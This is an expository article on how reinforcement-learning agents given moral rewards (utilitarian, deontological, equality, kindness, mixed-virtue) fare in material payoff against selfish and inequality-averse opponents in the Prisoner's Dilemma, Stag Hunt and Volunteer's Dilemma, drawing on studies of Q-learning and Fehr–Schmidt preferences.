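# Moral reward and material payoff: what moral agents gain and lose against selfish and inequality-averse opponents

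## The question, the games and the two scores

Game theory is the study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the other players do. Its usual measure of success is the material payoff, which is what a player receives under the game's rules for a given outcome. If a player also has a moral standard, a researcher can give it a second score, the moral reward, which measures how well an action or its outcome meets that standard. A player can do well on one score and badly on the other.

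The simplest case is a committed cooperator playing against a defector. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) simulates this pairing. Its kindness agent receives a moral reward of 5 whenever it cooperates, whatever the opponent does, and nothing when it defects. Against an opponent that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent learned to keep cooperating. This earns it the full moral reward each round but only 1 point from the game, where defecting would have earned it 2.

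Against a cooperative opponent instead of a defector, the same behaviour earns 3 points a round and exactly the same moral reward. The material payoff of a moral commitment therefore depends on the opponent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) states that rational agents will exploit an unconditional cooperator for their own gain. But an opponent that answers cooperation with cooperation could leave a moral agent better off than a selfish agent, and one that dislikes unequal payoffs may have little reason to exploit anybody. The question is which moral agents lose material payoff, against which opponents, and when that loss disappears or becomes a gain.

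### Social dilemmas

Researchers mostly study this question in social dilemmas, where a player may do better by not cooperating, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates. In the two-player version, both players choose at the same time, without communicating. Each player either cooperates (C), which benefits both players if both do it, or defects (D), which favours one player at the other's expense.

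Four payoffs describe a symmetric game of this kind. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P (punishment) when both defect. When one exploits the other, by defecting while the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must give a player more than mutual defection (R > P), more than cooperating with a defector (R > S), and more than an even mix of exploiting and being exploited (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

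Greed and fear are only names for subtractions here. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses them strictly in this sense and makes no claim about anyone's feelings. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is what it saves by defecting against a defector. The three games that Tennant and colleagues used differ in which of the two they contain (own payoff first in each pair):

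| Game | CC | CD | DC | DD | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two selfish players get 2 each when they could have had 3. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, somebody has to do a job. If one player volunteers, the other gets 5 by shirking and 4 by volunteering too. But if nobody volunteers both get 1, so a player who expects the other to shirk does better to volunteer and get 2. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can hunt a stag together or go after a hare alone. Each gets 5 for hunting the stag together, the most anyone can get, so neither has a reason to betray a reliable partner.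 But a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 1, so distrust is enough to send both after hares.

A selfish player's best choice can therefore depend on p, the probability it assigns to the opponent cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating yields 1 + 4p on average and defecting yields 2 + 2p, so a selfish player cooperates when p is above one half. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, cooperating yields 2 + 2p and defecting yields 1 + 4p, so a selfish player cooperates only when p is below one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields more in a single round whatever the value of p. This limits how much a moral agent can lose, because in two of the three games the moral action and the selfish action are the same against some opponents.

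Results from the small games are an imperfect guide to richer settings, because a table of four payoffs leaves a good deal out. Leibo and colleagues built two simulated worlds, one in which players gather apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, and one in which two wolves hunt the same prey. They calculated what cooperative and uncooperative ways of playing earned against each other, and found that both worlds were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Yet the same factor encouraged cooperation among the apple-gatherers and discouraged it among the wolves, which no one could have predicted from a payoff table.

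### Repeated play and Q-learning

Repetition can give a selfish player a reason to cooperate even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the opponent can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. The best-known responsive rule is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat is still a fixed opponent because its rule never changes, whereas a learning opponent changes its rule in response to what the agent does.

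Tennant and colleagues had their agents play the same game for 10,000 rounds and learn from it by reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one and shifts towards the actions that have brought more. The particular algorithm is Q-learning. Before each round the agent observes a state, which here is the pair of actions from the previous round. That makes four possible states. For each state and each of the two actions the agent stores a value estimate, written Q: the total reward it can expect, now and later, if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. The eight numbers are the whole of what the agent has learned. After every round it corrects one of them:

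Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action the agent took, r the reward it received and s′ the state that followed. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the new estimate (the reward just received plus the best value the agent expects from the next state) and the old one. The learning rate α, which was 0.01 in the study, sets how much of that gap each update closes.

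The discount factor γ, set at 0.9 in the study, makes later rewards count for less. A reward one round away counts for 90 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten rounds away for about 35 per cent. An endless stream of 1 point a round is therefore worth 10. Suppose two agents that learn from their payoffs cooperate in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one of them currently estimates the value of continued cooperation at 20. It receives 3 points, and the discounted value of the next state is 0.9 × 20 = 18. These add up to 21, so the agent raises its estimate a hundredth of the way from 20 to 21, which gives 20.01. The estimate stops rising at 30, because 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30.

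Whether a selfish player gains by cooperating depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.9, permanent cooperation against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth 30. Permanent defection is worth 22, from a payoff of 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round. If the discount factor is below one half, defection is worth more because the higher first-round payoff outweighs the later losses.

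An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate could settle early on a worse action, since it would rarely try the alternative. Q-learning agents therefore explore by acting at random some of the time. In the main experiments, the share of random actions fell steadily from 100 per cent at the start to zero by the last round. Tennant and colleagues also tried a constant 5 per cent, with each agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against another of its own type. The selfish agents then no longer learned one consistent strategy. About a third of the runs ended in mutual defection, and in the rest one selfish agent exploited the other, because early experience had locked the agents into their strategies. The kindness agents cooperated under both schedules.

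Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied learners with the same one-round memory in the same kind of game. They found that a low exploration rate, slow learning and a high weight on future rewards help such learners cooperate. So when selfish learners defect in an experiment, the result depends partly on the algorithm's settings.

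Two learners also make learning harder for each other. As Leibo and colleagues explain, each treats the other as part of its environment, which keeps changing as the other learns. Neither agent reasons about how its own behaviour will affect what the opponent does next.

### Why the reward can differ from the payoff

The designer can supply any number as r in the update rule, so r need not be the material payoff. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the standard an observer uses to judge the result. They showed that even on simple problems, an agent can do better by the observer's standard when it learns from some other reward. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) compare this split to a job, where intellectual enjoyment is an intrinsic reward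 and pay is an extrinsic one. Much of the literature likewise calls the moral reward "intrinsic" and the material payoff "extrinsic".

In the experiments with moral agents, r is the moral reward. Payoffs affect what an agent learns only if its moral reward is calculated from them. For example, a utilitarian agent's moral reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. When the moral reward doesn't depend on payoffs, the experimenters record them but the agent doesn't learn from them.

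For the kindness agent, cooperating forever is worth 5 a round, or 50 in total after discounting. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45. This gap of 5 is the same in every state, whatever the opponent does, so no amount of defection by the opponent can teach the agent to stop cooperating. For a selfish agent facing a permanent defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting throughout is worth 20, while cooperating once and then defecting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so it defects.

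For a selfish agent, the two scores are the same. Calling only the other agents "moral" is a convention, and Tennant and colleagues grant that selfishness can also count as a moral position, known as rational egoism. Moral rewards also lack a common unit. The kindness agent gets 5 for each cooperative act, while an agent that cares only about equality gets at most 1 per round. A researcher can therefore compare payoffs across types of agent, but not raw moral scores.

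Economists approached this subject by adding moral and social terms, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs, to the utility function, the formula for what a person tries to maximise. The *Homo moralis* model gives some weight to the payoff a player would get if both sides used that player's strategy, and *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) writes this model's formula into instructions for AI agents. By 2018 computer scientists had begun to turn social preferences into rewards for learning agents, and Tennant and colleagues extended the approach to rewards drawn from several moral theories. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses the still-open practical problem of how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation and resist exploitation.

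### Cost per act and cost per type

"Cost" can mean two things here, and they can have opposite signs.

Cost per act is the payoff an agent gives up in one round by cooperating instead of defecting, with the opponent's action held fixed. A cooperator who faces a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 1 instead of 2, so the cost per act is 1. The last two columns of the table above list this cost for every case. Greed is the cost against a cooperator, and fear is the cost against a defector. The cost is negative in the two cases where cooperating earns more than defecting: volunteering when the other player shirks, and hunting the stag with a willing partner.

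Cost per type is the payoff a selfish agent earns against a given opponent minus what the moral agent earns against the same opponent. If the selfish agent earns 2 a round against a permanent defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the kindness agent earns 1, the cost per type is 1. Here it equals the cost per act, because the opponent treats everyone alike and the two agents behave differently. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the selfish agent of Tennant and colleagues learned to cooperate with a permanent defector, because cooperating earns 2 a round and defecting earns 1. The kindness agent also cooperates, so its cost per type is zero.

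The two measures differ when the opponent responds to what the agent does. Against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each act of cooperation still earns the agent 1 less in that round than defecting would. But Tennant and colleagues report that their selfish agent ended up defecting against tit-for-tat in all of its runs. Once play has settled, that yields 2 a round, whereas an agent that always cooperates gets 3. The cost per type is therefore −1, meaning that the moral agent earns 1 more per round than the selfish one.

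That gain depends on the selfish agent having learned the game poorly. At the study's discount factor, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 30 and defecting 22, so a selfish agent that had learned the game well would have cooperated too, and the moral agent would have gained nothing over it. Cost per type compares a moral agent with the selfish agent that the experimenters trained using a particular exploration schedule and number of rounds. If that selfish agent learned badly, the measure understates the payoff that the moral agent gives up.

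## Writing a moral standard as a reward

Tennant and colleagues based the moral rewards in their 2023 experiments on three traditions in moral philosophy. In utilitarianism, whether an act is right depends on the total welfare it produces. In deontological ethics, it depends on whether the act complies with a norm or duty. According to virtue ethics, people should act from good traits of character, such as fairness or care for others.

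### The five formulas

Let m be the moral agent's material payoff in a round and o the opponent's. The moral reward for that round is:

- Utilitarian: m + o
- Deontological: −ξ if the agent defects and the opponent cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0
- Equality: 1 − |m − o| / (m + o)
- Kindness: ξ if the agent cooperates, otherwise 0
- Mixed-virtue: β × (equality reward) + (1 − β) × (kindness reward, rescaled so that cooperating counts as 1)

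The utilitarian agent's reward is the joint payoff, so a point for the opponent is worth as much to it as a point of its own. The deontological agent follows a norm of conditional cooperation, which forbids defecting against someone who has just cooperated. It loses ξ for each violation and gets nothing for compliance, so its best possible score is 0. The equality reward adapts the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to two players. It equals 1 when the payoffs are the same and falls as the gap between them grows relative to their total. The mixed-virtue agent's reward is a weighted sum of the two virtue rewards, where β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equality. The main experiments use β = 0.5.

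Tennant and colleagues set ξ (the Greek letter xi) to 5 because they wanted a strong signal, close to the highest payoff available in the three games. If an agent's reward is always either ξ or 0, changing ξ from 5 to 1 doesn't change its best action, because every total it compares shrinks by the same proportion. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, reused four of the five rewards in a population of 16 agents, along with antisocial counterparts. They also set ξ to 5 and report that smaller values did not affect the overall results.

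A reward's size does matter once a designer adds a second reward. An unscaled kindness reward of 5 would far outweigh an equality reward that never exceeds 1, so the mixed-virtue formula rescales the kindness reward. Even then, β = 0.5 doesn't give the two virtues equal influence. Because the equality reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma never falls below 0.4, the agent's choice changes the weighted equality reward by only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the weighted kindness reward.

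Tennant and colleagues sort the rewards in two ways, one of which separates consequences from norms. The utilitarian and equality rewards depend on consequences and are calculated from both players' payoffs. The deontological and kindness rewards depend on norms and use only the players' actions, so changing the payoff table would not change them. The mixed-virtue reward uses both payoffs and actions.

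The other division is between external and internal standards. An external standard is a norm that exists in society, like the one the deontological agent follows. An internal standard is one of the agent's own values, as in the equality, kindness and mixed-virtue rewards. Utilitarianism can be either. Unlike the division between consequences and norms, this one does not change the reward formulas. If a designer described the kindness agent as obeying a social rule of universal cooperation, its standard would become external, but its rewards and learned behaviour would stay the same.

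### What each reward favours in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The table gives the moral reward for every outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the agent's own action and payoff first.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Utilitarian | Deontological* | Equality | Kindness | Mixed-virtue (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| CD | 1, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| DC | 4, 1 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
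| DD | 2, 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

*If the opponent repeats its move from the previous round.

The deontological column includes that condition because the norm depends on the opponent's last move, and the agent has to choose before it sees the current one. If the opponent cooperated last round and both players now defect, the agent still loses 5. If the opponent defected last round and cooperates now, the agent can defect and exploit it without penalty.

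Against an opponent that reliably cooperates, all five moral agents earn a higher reward by cooperating than by defecting. The utilitarian agent gets 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, the deontological agent 0 and −5, the equality agent 1 and 0.4, the kindness agent 5 and 0, and the mixed-virtue agent 1 and 0.2. An experiment with only cooperative opponents could therefore separate moral agents from selfish ones, but could not easily separate the moral agents from each other.

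Against an opponent that reliably defects, the agents' rewards favor different actions. The utilitarian agent still does better by cooperating (5 versus 4), as does the kindness agent (5 versus 0). The mixed-virtue agent also does better by cooperating, but only by 0.7 to 0.5, and a heavier weight on equality would reverse this. The equality agent does better by defecting, because being exploited scores 0.4 and mutual defection scores 1. The deontological agent gets 0 either way. Looking further ahead doesn't break that tie, since it can always avoid future penalties by cooperating when the norm requires it. Its choice will depend on how the algorithm handles ties and on the lasting effects of early learning.

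The equality agent's choice is harder when it can't predict the opponent's move. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns an average moral reward of 0.4 + 0.6p and defecting earns 1 − 0.6p, so cooperation is better when p is above one half. The equality reward in effect turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of matching the other player's move. Against an opponent that cooperates or defects with equal probability, both actions earn an average of 0.7, which gives the agent no basis for preferring either.

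These comparisons cover one round at a time, while Q-learning also counts the discounted rewards of later rounds. A utilitarian agent might defect and accept a joint payoff of 4 now if that would get the opponent to cooperate later, but the kindness agent would never defect for that reason.

### What an act of cooperation costs

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's material payoff is 2, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player cooperates. Each player therefore gets 3 (2 + 2 − 1) when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 (2 − 1) and the defector gets 4 (2 + 2).

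The game is additive, meaning that each player's action has a fixed effect on the payoffs, whatever the other player does. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the opponent 2, so the joint payoff rises by 1. The utilitarian reward is therefore 4 with no cooperators, 5 with one and 6 with two.

Some Prisoner's Dilemmas work differently. In a common textbook version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating costs 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The version in the 2024 study by Tennant and colleagues is additive, with the same cost of 1, but cooperating gives the opponent 3.

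The Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt aren't additive either. The next table compares cooperation and defection against each kind of opponent in all three games.

| Game | Opponent | Agent's payoff if it cooperates | Agent's payoff if it defects | Cost per act | Opponent's gain from the act | Change in joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
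| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defects | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Cooperates | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Defects | 2 | 1 | −1 | 4 | +5 |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperates | 5 | 4 | −1 | 4 | +5 |
| Stag Hunt | Defects | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

Cooperation always raises the joint payoff, so the utilitarian agent has a reason to cooperate in every row. Cooperating lowers its own payoff in four rows and raises it in the other two.

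The table also shows that being exploited is different from giving up points to act morally. An agent that cooperates with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 1 point, 2 fewer than if both had cooperated. The opponent's defection causes that loss. The agent's own decision to cooperate lowers its payoff by 1 point, since it would have received 2 by defecting. An agent whose partner cooperates also gives up 1 point by cooperating, receiving 3 instead of 4, but it is not exploited.

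The reverse happens in the Volunteer's Dilemma. An agent that volunteers while the other player shirks counts as exploited under the usual definition, and gets 2 points while the shirker gets 5. But it gave up nothing by volunteering, since it would have got only 1 point if it had shirked too. Counting how often an agent is exploited therefore doesn't measure what it gave up.

Cost per act also measures only the material payoff lost by cooperating, and a moral standard doesn't always favour cooperation. Against a defector in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the equality agent scores 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57, if it volunteers, and 1 if it shirks. The moral act is therefore to defect, which lowers the agent's material payoff from 2 to 1 and the opponent's from 5 to 1.

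### How well the formulas represent the ethics

Tennant and colleagues describe their rewards as simplified but representative of key ethical systems. In *Hybrid Approaches*, they concede that turning complex moral frameworks into elementary reward functions simplifies reality, but reply that the frameworks are themselves abstractions from human life and have served philosophy for centuries. This is a fair defence of simplifying in general, though it doesn't settle whether a particular formula keeps the part of the theory that matters. Each formula also produces at least one odd result.

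The deontological reward doesn't restrict how an agent treats a defector. Two deontological agents can defect against each other forever without violating the norm, and both receive 0, the highest possible score. Many people would accept that an agent may defend itself against a defector, but a norm that never gives anyone a reason to restart cooperation is a limited version of duty.

There are other ways to write a standard in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, who asked whether a person could want everyone to act on the same principle. The *Homo moralis* formula in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* puts some weight on the payoff an agent would get if both players acted as it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that puts all its weight on that payoff compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 2 for mutual defection, so it cooperates even with defectors.

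A penalty of 5 is also not quite a prohibition, because Q-learning weighs it against other rewards. It works as a ban here only because the deontological agent has no other rewards. *Human-Like Moral Decisions by Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shiravand and André, 2024) argues more generally that algorithms that learn values have difficulty accounting for deontological judgments.

Their own simulations show that such an algorithm can still produce behaviour that looks rule-based. In their game, a producer decides whether to make a resource and a scrounger decides whether to take it. Taking the resource gives the highest joint payoff but leaves the producer worse off than if it had made nothing. Two agents swapped roles at random. In one condition, each learned from its own payoff as producer and from the joint payoff as scrounger.

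The result depended on how the agents assigned credit. When they updated only the value of their latest action, usually nobody produced anything. When they also credited or blamed their earlier choices as scroungers for the current payoff, the most common outcome was that producers produced and scroungers left the resource alone. Taking it would have raised the joint payoff in that round, but a selfish producer who keeps losing the resource has a reason to stop making it. The scroungers were learning from a utilitarian reward, but an observer might have concluded that they were following a rule against taking other people's property. So a researcher can't safely infer an agent's moral reward from its behaviour alone.

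The equality reward gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection the same score of 1, even in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. If only equality matters, making everyone equally badly off is no worse than making everyone equally well off.

The indifference can keep a learning agent defecting. Suppose an equality agent and a tit-for-tat player have been defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At the study's discount factor of 0.9, continued defection earns the agent a discounted moral reward of 10. The agent could restore cooperation by cooperating once while tit-for-tat still defects, but it would then earn 0.4 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 9.4. It therefore earns more moral reward by continuing to defect, although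 both players would be materially better off if it restored cooperation.

A different formula would avoid this. In *Hybrid Approaches*, Tennant and colleagues list the lowest payoff any player gets as another possible reward. They connect it with the "veil of ignorance", the idea of choosing how to divide things without knowing which share will be one's own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this reward is 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1 when either player exploits the other. An agent that used it would still defect against a committed defector but would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

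Dividing by the total payoff also means that the same gap can earn different equality rewards. A gap of 3 points scores 0.4 when the players' payoffs total 5 points and 0.57 when they total 7. In the 2024 version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exploited player gets 0 and the exploiter 4, so the equality reward for that outcome is 0. Exploitation therefore earns a lower equality reward in this version than in the other, although the exploiter's payoff is 4 in both.

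The kindness reward does not depend on consequences. An agent would receive a reward of 5 for choosing the action labelled "cooperate" even in a game where that action hurt everyone, so the designer has to attach the label correctly in advance. This is easy in a game with two actions, but Tennant and colleagues say it is still an open question how to obtain such a reward structure for open-ended tasks.

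Even the utilitarian reward, the most familiar of the five, doesn't depend on how the total payoff is divided. It is 5 whether the agent exploits the opponent or the opponent exploits the agent. In any single round of these games, a utilitarian agent always raises the total by cooperating, so it would sacrifice only itself, whereas a standard complaint against utilitarianism is that it can justify sacrificing a few people for the good of the majority.

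Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to the general method. They argue that a single reward number hides conflicts between moral values, and that it would be better to keep a separate score for each value. The mixed-virtue agent illustrates this. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 1 on equality and 1 on kindness, while defecting scores 0.4 and 0, so cooperating is better whatever the weights. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0.4 on equality and 1 on kindness, while defecting scores 1 and 0. Neither action is better on both, so which one gets the higher reward depends on the designer's choice of β. The combined scores, 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, make this conflict between two virtues look like a small difference in moral quality.

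They also think of a virtue as a stable habit, one that persists when incentives, partners or circumstances change. By that test, "virtue" fits some of these agents better than others. The equality agent cooperates or defects depending on whom it meets. The kindness agent cooperates with everyone, but its habit depends on its reward. If the designer switched that reward to the material payoff and let the agent continue learning, Q-learning would gradually overwrite its eight stored numbers, and it could end up playing like a selfish agent.

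As an alternative, Ghasemi and Crowley discuss giving the agent a template of virtuous behaviour and subtracting a penalty from its objective when its choices stray from the template. In an earlier experiment with this method, a larger penalty led the agent to choose the virtuous action more often. But the agent faced no other learning agents in the role-playing environment, which was inspired by the game *Papers, Please*, so the experiment can't show how this behaviour would hold up against an exploiter. The agent also still maximised one number, its reward minus the weighted penalty. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether any method can avoid this, and suggest that the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

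## Choosing the opponent: selfish or inequality-averse

How much a moral agent earns depends on how its opponent responds to cooperation and defection. The table shows the opponent's score for each outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The last column uses the Fehr–Schmidt formula, explained below, in which α and β are weights.

| Opponent's move, agent's move | Payoffs (opponent, agent) | Selfish opponent | Equality agent as opponent | Fehr–Schmidt opponent |
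|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3, 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| C, D | 1, 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 − 3α |
| D, C | 4, 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 − 3β |
| D, D | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

### The selfish opponent

In a single round, a selfish opponent always gains by defecting. The agent's cooperation gives the opponent 2 points whether or not the opponent cooperates, so it has no reason to cooperate in return.

Repetition can give a selfish opponent a reason to cooperate, but only if the agent's later moves depend on what the opponent did. At a discount factor of 0.9, a selfish player does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat than by defecting. But against an agent that always cooperates, permanent defection earns it 40 and permanent cooperation only 30. Both agents treat a cooperator equally well, but only tit-for-tat punishes defection. The kindness agent would never answer defection with defection, and the deontological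 agent may do so but has no incentive to.

Simple learners often settle on defection even where repetition could support cooperation. In the main experiments of Tennant and colleagues, both agents begin by acting at random. While the opponent moves at random, an agent can't influence its next move, so defecting is worth 1 point more in every state, and two selfish agents both learn to defect. Once they explore less, an agent that tries cooperating meets a defector, gets 1 instead of 2 and usually sees no improvement in the next round. To reach cooperation, both agents would have to switch at about the same time and keep cooperating while their estimates slowly caught up.

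The selfish agent also ended up defecting against tit-for-tat, which responds to the agent's moves from the start, so random early play can't be the whole explanation.

### Two meanings of inequality aversion

The equality agent is rewarded only for equality, and in all three games the payoffs are equal exactly when both players make the same move. As an opponent, it therefore tries to match the agent's move.

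This resembles tit-for-tat, except that tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, while the equality agent has to predict the current one. If an agent strictly alternates between cooperating and defecting, tit-for-tat never matches it after the first round, but an equality agent that had learned the pattern would match it every time.

The other meaning comes from a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. A Fehr–Schmidt player values its own payoff but loses utility when the payoffs are unequal. With two players, where x is its own payoff and y is the other player's, the formula is:

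U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The weight α applies to how far the player is behind, and β to how far it is ahead. These are not the learning rate α or the mixed-virtue weight β from earlier sections. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people have a larger α than β, meaning they mind being behind more than being ahead.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Fehr–Schmidt opponent facing a cooperator gets 3 if it cooperates. If it defects, it gets 4 but ends up 3 points ahead, so its utility is 4 − 3β. It therefore cooperates when β is at least 1/3 (at exactly 1/3 the two choices tie). With a lower β, it exploits a cooperator just as a selfish opponent would, even though it dislikes inequality.

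Against a defector, defecting gives an inequality-averse player a utility of 2. Cooperating gives it a payoff of 1 and leaves it 3 points behind, for a utility of 1 − 3α. It therefore defects whatever its weights.

A Fehr–Schmidt opponent that is unsure what the agent will do can be harder to persuade to cooperate than the equality agent. If β is above 1/3, it cooperates only when it thinks the agent will cooperate with a probability above (1 + 3α) / (3α + 3β), compared with one half for the equality agent. With β at 0.5, that threshold is 2/3 if α is 0, 5/6 if α is 0.5 and 8/9 if α is 1. The threshold rises with α because an opponent that more strongly dislikes being behind is hurt more by being exploited. If α is at least as large as β, and β is no more than 1, the threshold is at least 2/3. An agent that is still exploring at random cooperates only half the time, so a Fehr–Schmidt learner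 of this kind would have reason to defect against it at first.

A Fehr–Schmidt opponent also prefers mutual cooperation, which gives it 3, to mutual defection, which gives it 2. The equality agent is indifferent between them. The Fehr–Schmidt player may therefore have a reason to end a run of mutual defection against a tit-for-tat player, whereas the equality agent would continue it. At a discount factor of 0.9, defecting forever is worth 20 to the Fehr–Schmidt player. Cooperating once to restore cooperation is worth 1 − 3α in the current round and 27 from later rounds, so it is worthwhile unless α is above about 2.7.

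This opponent behaves differently in the other two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish opponent volunteers if it expects the agent to shirk, because 2 points are better than 1. A Fehr–Schmidt opponent that volunteered would be 3 points behind the agent, so it volunteers only if α is at most 1/3. With a higher α, it shirks too, giving up a point to avoid falling behind, and the agent gets 1 instead of 5. In the Stag Hunt, selfish opponents and Fehr–Schmidt opponents with any weights all cooperate with a reliable partner, so playing it with reliable partners can't show whether an opponent dislikes inequality.

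### Inequality aversion as a reward for learning agents

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the Fehr–Schmidt utility into a reward for learning agents. In a game with many steps, players earn rewards at different moments, so an agent that has just eaten an apple appears better off than one that is about to eat. They therefore compared running totals, in which an agent's old total shrinks by a fixed factor at each step before its new reward is added. The formula then subtracts from the agent's reward α times the average amount by which its total is behind those of the other agents, and β times the average amount by which it is ahead.

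Groups of five agents played in two simulated worlds where each apple was worth 1 point. In Cleanup, waste builds up in the water and stops apples from growing, so some agent has to leave the orchard to clean, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both worlds an agent could fine another, which reduced its own score by 1 point and the target's by 50. Agents that learned only from their own payoffs did badly in both worlds.

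Hughes and colleagues tested aversion to being ahead and aversion to being behind separately. When all five agents disliked being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned in Cleanup and the group collected many more apples. The same aversion helped only a little in Harvest. Aversion to being behind didn't help in Cleanup, where a fine can punish a free-rider but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. But in Harvest, a single agent with this aversion was enough to sustain the apples, because it fined those that took too many. The fines used up a huge share of what the group earned.

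When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. They argue that inequality works as an early warning because it appears at once, while the damage from over-harvesting comes much later and is hard for a learner to connect to its own actions.

In smaller two-player tests, agents averse to being ahead gave away some of their own apples, which could only lower their payoff. Agents averse to being behind destroyed a richer player's apples, though they gained nothing by it. The first kind of opponent may share its payoff with a moral agent that has less, while the second may attack a moral agent that has simply had a better start.

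Agents with the two aversions also fare differently against defectors. Hughes and colleagues describe agents averse to being ahead as "quite exploitable". Such an agent incurs no penalty when a free-rider overtakes it, so the aversion gives it no reason to fight back. Their evidence is indirect, namely that cooperation required a group made up of such agents. They did not calculate how much payoff one of these agents loses against defectors, which an estimate of the loss per type would require.

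Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a β of 0.05 would make exploiting a cooperator worth 3.85, compared with 3 for cooperating. The numbers don't transfer exactly, since gaps between running totals can grow large and make a small weight matter more. But an experimenter can't assume that weights from one game will produce the same opponent in another.

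### What later fairness rewards add

The agents in Hughes and colleagues' experiments could see each other's rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this information. Each agent learned a model that predicted its own rewards from events such as eating an apple, then used it to estimate the others' rewards.

In a five-agent version of Cleanup, agents with a purely benevolent reward based on the others' true payoffs produced the most apples, about 1,530 an episode. But the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequality-averse agents that used estimated payoffs and a forecast of what each agent would earn next produced about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Nash welfare, a type of average that falls towards zero when anyone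 gets nothing, was 270 for the inequality-averse group and 70 for the benevolent one.

Inequality aversion worked worse here when agents knew the true payoffs. With a strong penalty for being ahead, these agents stopped eating, apparently because anyone who had just eaten looked far ahead of those who were cleaning. The forecast corrected this by including the apples that a cleaner could soon expect. But when each agent could see only the area around itself, the forecasts became misleading and cooperation collapsed.

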